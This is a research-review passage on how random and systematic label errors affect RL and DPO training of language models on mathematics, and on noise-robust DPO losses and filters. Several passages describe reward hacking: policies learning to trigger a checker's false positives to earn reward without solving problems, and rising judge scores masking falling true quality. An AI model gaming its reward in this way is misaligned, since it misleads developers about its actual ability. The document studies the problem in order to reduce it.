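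The best-known evidence that policies tolerate random errors comes from Lv and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every solution to a random share of them. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.9% with no reversals and at 72.0% with 40% of the problems reversed, where $J$ is only 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero.

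Most of the policy's improvement had little to do with correct labels, so the drop of less than four points is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking the answers. That policy peaked at 70.2% before its solutions grew too long to finish. Training with correct labels scored only 5.6 points higher, and reversing 40% of the labels removed about two thirds of that advantage. The policy probably already had most of the necessary ability and needed to learn how to lay out a solution.

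Llama-3.1-8B learned less than Qwen even with perfect rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the problems. With $J$ at 0.4, the theory predicts only slower learning. It follows average changes and leaves out the random variation around them, which may matter more for a policy that seldom produces useful reasoning.

It also matters whether the errors affect whole problems or single solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming study in which reversing 10% of single rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2 points. Lv and colleagues had earlier assumed that reversing single rewards would hardly matter. DPO should react differently, because errors on single solutions mostly create ties, while errors that affect a whole problem flip preference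 pairs.

Even if errors affect only how fast a policy learns ("rate, not fate"), they can leave a DPO policy worse, because offline training usually stops after a fixed number of passes. $\beta$ also ties the policy to its reference model, and in reinforcement learning a similar penalty makes the final accuracy depend on $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in a study with a fixed number of passes and such a penalty. The two experiments that reversed DPO pairs in mathematics, by Tu and colleagues and by Abas and colleagues, also suggest less tolerance of errors than Lv and colleagues found.

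### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are completely random, $J$ is zero and a policy should learn nothing. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

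One explanation for the gains from random rewards involves clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Clipping can favour what the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style resembling code, which works well for it, and Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthened this habit. A later study found the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and pointed to the strength of the starting model instead.

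Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama could for only 3.8%. On a new set of problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also found that Qwen's starting score dropped sharply with the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the policy back to its score without the template.

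*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorised problems don't fully explain why noisy rewards can work. It compared models on several kinds of task and found that noisy rewards worked where the model was already strong, whether or not it had seen the test. Correct rewards still gave the best results for every model and task. The explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that an experiment with a strong Qwen model and an old benchmark can make poor labels look much better than they are.

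This may affect some of the DPO evidence too. Tu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B with repeated rounds of DPO, so some of its improvement could come from better formatting or recalled answers. The clipping explanation doesn't apply to DPO because its loss has no clipping. Random labels also don't push the policy in any particular direction on average, and the policy did not improve when Gao and colleagues used them in summarisation.

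### Errors with a pattern

*Spurious Rewards* also reported that a policy trained entirely on wrong answers came within five points of one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers came from the model's own attempts that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) checked them in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4% were correct or could not be ruled out. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to match two forms of the same answer.

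After removing these, Zhu and Kang had 12,769 problems with answers that were almost certainly wrong. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded for any solution that put its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over several tests.

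These errors follow a pattern, since each wrong label rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. With these labels, the policy earned rewards more easily than with correct ones, and its solutions became less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before training.

Zhu and Kang's results differ less from those of Lv and colleagues than the two titles suggest. With half of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's policies lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, close to the 3.8-point loss that Lv and colleagues found with 40% of problems reversed. $J$ does not predict the more extreme case either. When every label was wrong, correct solutions never earned a reward and $J$ was negative, but the policy's single-attempt accuracy still rose above its starting level, probably because the policy learned the right format.

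Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as labels. The policy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, depending on the test. Random labels are very different from random rewards because nearly every sensible solution earns nothing, and the few rewards go to solutions that happen to end in the random number.

Human errors can also harm training. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

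The errors of model judges also seem partly systematic. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy means $J$ is about 0.6. If the errors had been random, the less accurate judges should still have improved the policy, only more slowly.

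Egashira and colleagues added different kinds of error to a perfect checker for arithmetic tasks and compared their effects. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy found other ways to write correct answers. Systematic false positives could stop progress early or destroy the policy's ability, because it could earn the reward without solving the problem. Neither the error rate nor $J$ at the start of training predicted which outcome would occur. Some errors that were rare at first did the most damage, because the policy learned to trigger them.

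In offline DPO, the judge never scores the policy's new solutions, so the policy can't discover ones that the judge wrongly scores highly. But it can still learn any pattern in the labels, such as a judge's bias toward neat solutions, much as Geng and colleagues' policy learned to write bold headings. The closest test in mathematics is Rao and colleagues' experiment with corrupted answer keys, in which the policy eventually got worse. Nobody seems to have compared random and systematic errors at the same rate in a single round of DPO.

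A judge's explanations may help to distinguish the two kinds. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of human experts' reasons for a preference also appeared in a judge's explanation. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy on chat responses, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both judges chose the right response, but o3 checked the lengths and noticed that the other response left out the product's name, while o3-mini relied on emojis and a heading that said the advertisements were under the limit.

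A judge that relies on such a heading will be right as long as the heading is true, but its accuracy could fall quickly once a policy produces false headings. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge for correct reasons as well as correct verdicts, its benchmark accuracy rose, and a policy trained with it did 7% better at creative writing. Because the judge's accuracy also improved, we can't tell from this experiment how much the better reasons helped by themselves.

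### Judging a policy that changes

Judges catch a smaller share of a solver's mistakes when the solver is stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. *Variation in Verification* found the same trend for nearly all of the 15 judges tested, in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Judges became slightly better at recognising correct solutions as the solver improved, but not by enough to compensate.

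If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of correct solutions from either model, its $J$ would be 0.63 for Llama's solutions and 0.12 for Qwen3's. If half of the solutions were correct, a developer using DPO would need about 13 times as many problems to get as clear a training signal from Qwen3's solutions as from Llama's.

Switching to a somewhat better judge may not help much. When *Variation in Verification* used judges to filter out wrong mathematics solutions from strong models, accuracy rose by 10 points at most, and GPT-4o had only a small advantage over Qwen2.5-7B. Thinking judges may do better, although they too had more trouble catching strong models' mistakes.

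These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. DPO rarely changes a policy as much as Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues' policies, for example, improved by less than five points on AIME. The fall from 68% to 17% therefore suggests that old error rates may not hold for a new policy, but the change within one training run is probably smaller.

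There is still little evidence from within training runs. Gupta and Joshi describe one reinforcement learning run with majority votes in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In a study of medical questions, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. For judges given a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi consider the decline a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

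This problem doesn't arise in a single round of offline DPO, because the judge evaluates only the starting policy's solutions. If a developer has measured $t$ and $f$ on that policy's solutions to similar problems, the figures apply to the whole training set. They become out of date only when the trained policy generates the solutions for another round.

Online DPO has no such protection. The clearest measurement comes from creative writing, where Raychev and colleagues' judge gave a policy higher and higher scores while the reference evaluator's scores for it fell. There seems to be no comparable measurement for mathematics, so it is unknown how much of the advantage online DPO has with an answer key would remain with a reward model that gets worse as the policy improves.

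A developer who updates the sampling model only every 100 steps, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in one run, could retest the judge on fresh solutions before each update and stop if $t-f$ had fallen too far.

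## Loss functions and filters that allow for wrong labels

A better loss function can undo some of the harm from flipped pairs, but it can't replace a better reward model. If a loss could find and ignore every flipped pair in GPT-4.1's labels, 53% of the remaining pairs would rank a correct solution above an incorrect one on problems that the policy solves half the time, and the rest would be ties. Libra-MATH's labels reach 68% without correction. Developers can also drop doubtful pairs or query the judge several times. Dropping pairs leaves less training data, especially on hard problems, and repeated queries help only if the judge doesn't repeat its mistakes.

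### Three corrected losses

Let $m$ be the margin of a pair and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ its ordinary DPO loss. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes $m$ to $-m$. Two of the corrections use the flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a pair's label is flipped. They assume that the developer knows $\varepsilon$ and that it is the same for every pair, whatever the responses contain.

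Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit Eric Mitchell with conservative DPO (cDPO), which treats each label as only probably right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This is a form of label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfident classifiers. Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

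$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the true labels. If $m$ is the margin under the true label, the two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is $[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2]/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1.

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu and colleagues, doesn't need a flip rate. It replaces the average loss over the pairs with

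$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The effect is to multiply each pair's usual weight by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, relative to the average of that quantity. A pair that the policy ranks against its label therefore counts for less, and a smaller $\beta'$ makes the reduction sharper. The assumption is that such a disagreement more often means a wrong label than a lesson the policy has yet to learn. Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising for the worst case, although the formula favours the pairs with the lowest loss.

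### The weight on each pair

Among GPT-4.1's pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, 16.5% are flipped. The table shows the weight each loss puts on a pair at this flip rate. The last column gives the average push towards the correct solution, counting flipped pairs as negative, if the policy ranks every correct solution above the incorrect one by a margin of 3.

| Loss | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 3 | Weight at margin −3 | Average push |
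|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.34 | −0.12 | 0.79 | −0.23 |
| rDPO | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

(Dr. DPO's weights depend on the other pairs. The figure for margin 0 assumes that all pairs have that margin, and the other two come from the situation in the last column.)

The cDPO weight is the DPO weight minus $\varepsilon$. It becomes negative once the margin exceeds 1.6, and training then reduces the margin, which stops the policy from fitting any single label without limit. But when the policy treats similar pairs alike, flipped labels already keep ordinary DPO's average margin at 1.6. Smoothing the labels as well counts the noise twice and lowers the best margin to about 1.0.

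For rDPO, the weight is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Its average push of 0.05 is what ordinary DPO would give with perfect labels. However, the weight on a single pair never falls below 0.25, so training keeps pushing the policy towards a label it has already fitted, even if that label is wrong. The loss is also noisy. At a true margin of 3, the clean loss is 0.05, but random label flips give the rDPO estimate of it a standard deviation of 1.7.

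At the start of training, every margin is zero and each loss gives all its pairs the same weight. The correction then only changes the size of the step, much like a different learning rate. The small $\beta$ and low learning rate that Zhou and colleagues used probably kept their margins close to zero, so these losses would have made little difference.

Flipped labels destroy information that rDPO doesn't recover, even in theory. Under simplifying assumptions about the policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.2 times as many for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 times as many for Libra-MATH, before counting ties.

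### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues had a small GPT-2 model complete film reviews and rewarded positive sentiment. They flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. This was a favourable test, because they had set the flip rate themselves and removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

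Wu and colleagues compared the losses on Anthropic's chat data. The table shows how often the trained policy's implicit reward ranked unseen pairs in the same order as the dataset's labels.

| Pairs flipped (%) | DPO (%) | cDPO (%) | rDPO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40 | 55.2 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

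Dr. DPO with 40% of the pairs flipped did about as well as DPO with 30% flipped, so the better loss helped roughly as much as cutting the labeller's error rate by ten percentage points. This gain is useful but smaller than the gap between a poor judge and a good one.

Dr. DPO was already 2.6 points ahead with no added label flips, and its lead was only one point larger with 40% of labels flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the early lead to labels that were wrong in the original data. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, ordinary DPO beat the robust methods when there was no added noise. That test used a different task, writing reward functions from health workers' instructions.

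Win rates with 40% of labels flipped favour Dr. DPO more strongly, at 61.7% against 49.0% for DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate with no labels flipped was only 56.7%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the policy, so these win rates may be uncertain by several points.

Qu and colleagues tested all three losses as baselines for their own method, which makes their results a useful check. They trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and on dialogue with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped, and used GPT-5.1 to compare the results with those of ordinary DPO. rDPO and Dr. DPO beat DPO in all six settings, while cDPO lost to it in all six. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, for example, cDPO won 14% of comparisons and lost 36%.

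### Estimating the reliability of each pair

A judge is more likely to be wrong about some solutions than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ and train on

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label, allowing for a flip. If $\varepsilon_x$ is one half, the pair has no effect, and if it is higher, training favours the response labelled as worse. A small model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the policy and implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the policy.

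On a general chat dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the new loss ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for rDPO, which did worse than guessing. But Xu and colleagues flipped every pair that scored above a threshold on a rule based on the same kinds of feature the loss uses, so correcting the labels only required learning that rule and reversing it. Accuracy with the new loss was higher at 40% flips than at 10%, probably because more flips made the rule easier to learn. The experiment shows that a correction can work well when the pattern of errors is visible in features such as length, and that rDPO can fail badly when flips aren't random.

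*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that depend on length. Its method reduces the weight of pairs whose margin could shrink after a small change to the policy. The method does not estimate a noise rate, and the paper reports better results than with noise-robust losses.

Qu and colleagues instead learn a weight for each pair, which a small network computes from the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. To train this network without clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy prefers the same response for both versions of a prompt. With 30% of dialogue labels flipped, their method won 74% of comparisons with DPO, while Dr. DPO won 61%. With 40% flipped, each won about 40%, with many ties.

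The learned weights explain only part of this. On summaries with 20% of pairs flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for pairs with the right label and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The policy still won more often than it lost there, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than spotting flipped pairs. A fixed weight of $\sigma(m)$, with nothing to learn, also beat DPO in all six settings. Its win rate was about level with the learned method's in one setting and 2.5 to 12 points lower in the other five, so learning the weights helped.

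None of these tests used mathematics. Wang and colleagues, who analysed errors in majority votes, did test a version of Dr. DPO on reasoning. Their prompt-conditional Dr. DPO compares pairs only with others from the same problem, and sets

$$\beta'_x=2\times\text{the share of solutions that give the most common answer}$$

Suppose the policy agrees with one pair's label with probability 0.9 and with another's with probability 0.3. The first pair's multiplier is 1.8 times the second's if 90% of solutions share an answer, and 6.2 times if only 30% do. Updates are therefore more cautious when the vote is close.

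The method beat the strongest competing method in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test, tied with it in four and did worse in six. In the other two, every method collapsed. The competing methods also trained on unlabelled test problems, but they differed in more than the loss, and Wang and colleagues report no run with ordinary DPO or Dr. DPO on the same votes. The best evidence for varying $\beta'_x$ comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, where replacing it with a constant lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500 and from 45.8% to 42.0% on a competition test with only 83 problems.

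### Dropping doubtful pairs

Filtering does not require a new loss function. Filtered DPO, as *PORT* (2026) describes it, uses a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair and drops pairs whose two scores are too close. A developer who already has scores from the labelling stage can filter the pairs without scoring them again.

Filtering can remove a lot of data. To get a cleaner dataset for their experiments, Xu and colleagues removed pairs with a score difference of 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 pairs. By the earlier estimate, the value of a dataset grows with the number of pairs times the square of $a+b-1$, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of flipped ones. Removing 31% of the pairs therefore increases the dataset's value only if $a+b-1$ rises by at least a fifth. For GPT-4.1 on balanced problems, it would have to rise from 0.38 to 0.46.

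A filter can easily be too strict. In Prasad and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, the strictest threshold gave the most accurate labels but the worst policy. Qu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when choosing which examples could guide their weighting network. With 40% of the labels flipped, raising the required confidence from 60% to 70% lowered the win rate on summaries from 61% to 53%.

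### Asking the judge several times

A thinking judge samples its reasoning, so it may reach a different verdict on a second attempt. A developer could take the majority of three verdicts, or keep only solutions on which all three agree. The table applies both rules to Libra-MATH, with four solutions per problem and half of them correct. It assumes the best case, in which each verdict is an independent draw at the judge's benchmark error rates. The last column multiplies the number of pairs by the square of $a+b-1$.

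| Rule | Pairs per problem | Pairs in the right order (%) | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1.22 | 68 | 0.51 |
| Majority of three | 1.23 | 82 | 0.82 |
| All three agree | 0.51 | 97 | 0.48 |

Requiring agreement makes nearly all the labels right but discards so many solutions that the data is no more useful than before. Taking the majority vote keeps almost all the solutions and makes the data about 60% more useful. If problems are plentiful, though, a developer could get the same improvement by labelling 60% more of them once, which takes fewer judgements than labelling each solution three times. Repeated judging therefore makes most sense when problems are scarce.

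Real gains would be smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If Libra-MATH accepts the same quarter of incorrect solutions every time, taking three verdicts instead of one filters out none of them. If it accepts a particular wrong solution more than half of the time, extra verdicts can even make a majority vote more likely to accept that solution. Nobody seems to have measured how repeated verdicts affect a policy trained by DPO.

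Requiring strict agreement also favours easy problems. The judge in Gupta and Joshi's study often rejected correct solutions to hard problems. If its verdicts were independent, requiring three acceptances in a row would keep 98% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems but only 13% in the hardest. The filter would remove most of the rare correct solutions from which the policy could learn something new. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty would keep more of them but would make the labels less accurate.

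A developer could keep a doubtful pair, use the split between verdicts to estimate its flip rate, and put that estimate into Xu and colleagues' loss. The pair's influence would then fall gradually as the verdicts became more evenly divided, without a cut-off. But if the judge made the same mistake every time, the estimated flip rate would be zero even though the label was wrong.

### Ties and confident mistakes

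Corrections for flips address the smaller part of the problem, because judges produce far more ties than flipped pairs. When both solutions in a pair are incorrect, neither order is right, so the pair lacks the true label that cDPO and rDPO assume. At the start of training, rDPO increases the weight of these pairs and of informative pairs by half, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of a tied pair only if the policy disagrees with its label. More accurate verdicts reduce both ties and flips.

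The flip rate is also hard to know without an answer key, and an estimate from one policy may not hold for another. If rDPO used GPT-4.1's flip rate on Libra-MATH's more accurate labels, the overestimate would keep the average push from ever dropping below about 0.19, however large the margin became.

Systematic errors are even harder to handle because they can look like reliable labels. If a judge always leaves out the second friend in the problem about James's letters, it prefers the same wrong solution every time, so neither a confidence filter nor asking the judge again would remove the pair. If the policy tends to make the same mistake, it will quickly learn to rank the pair as labelled, and Dr. DPO will then give that pair more weight than a pair that contradicts the mistake.

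Prompt-conditional Dr. DPO has the same weakness, since it corrects most strongly when the vote is close. As Wang and colleagues' Qwen model converged on wrong answers to the AIME 2025 problems, the method treated the labels as increasingly stable, so its correction weakened as the policy collapsed.
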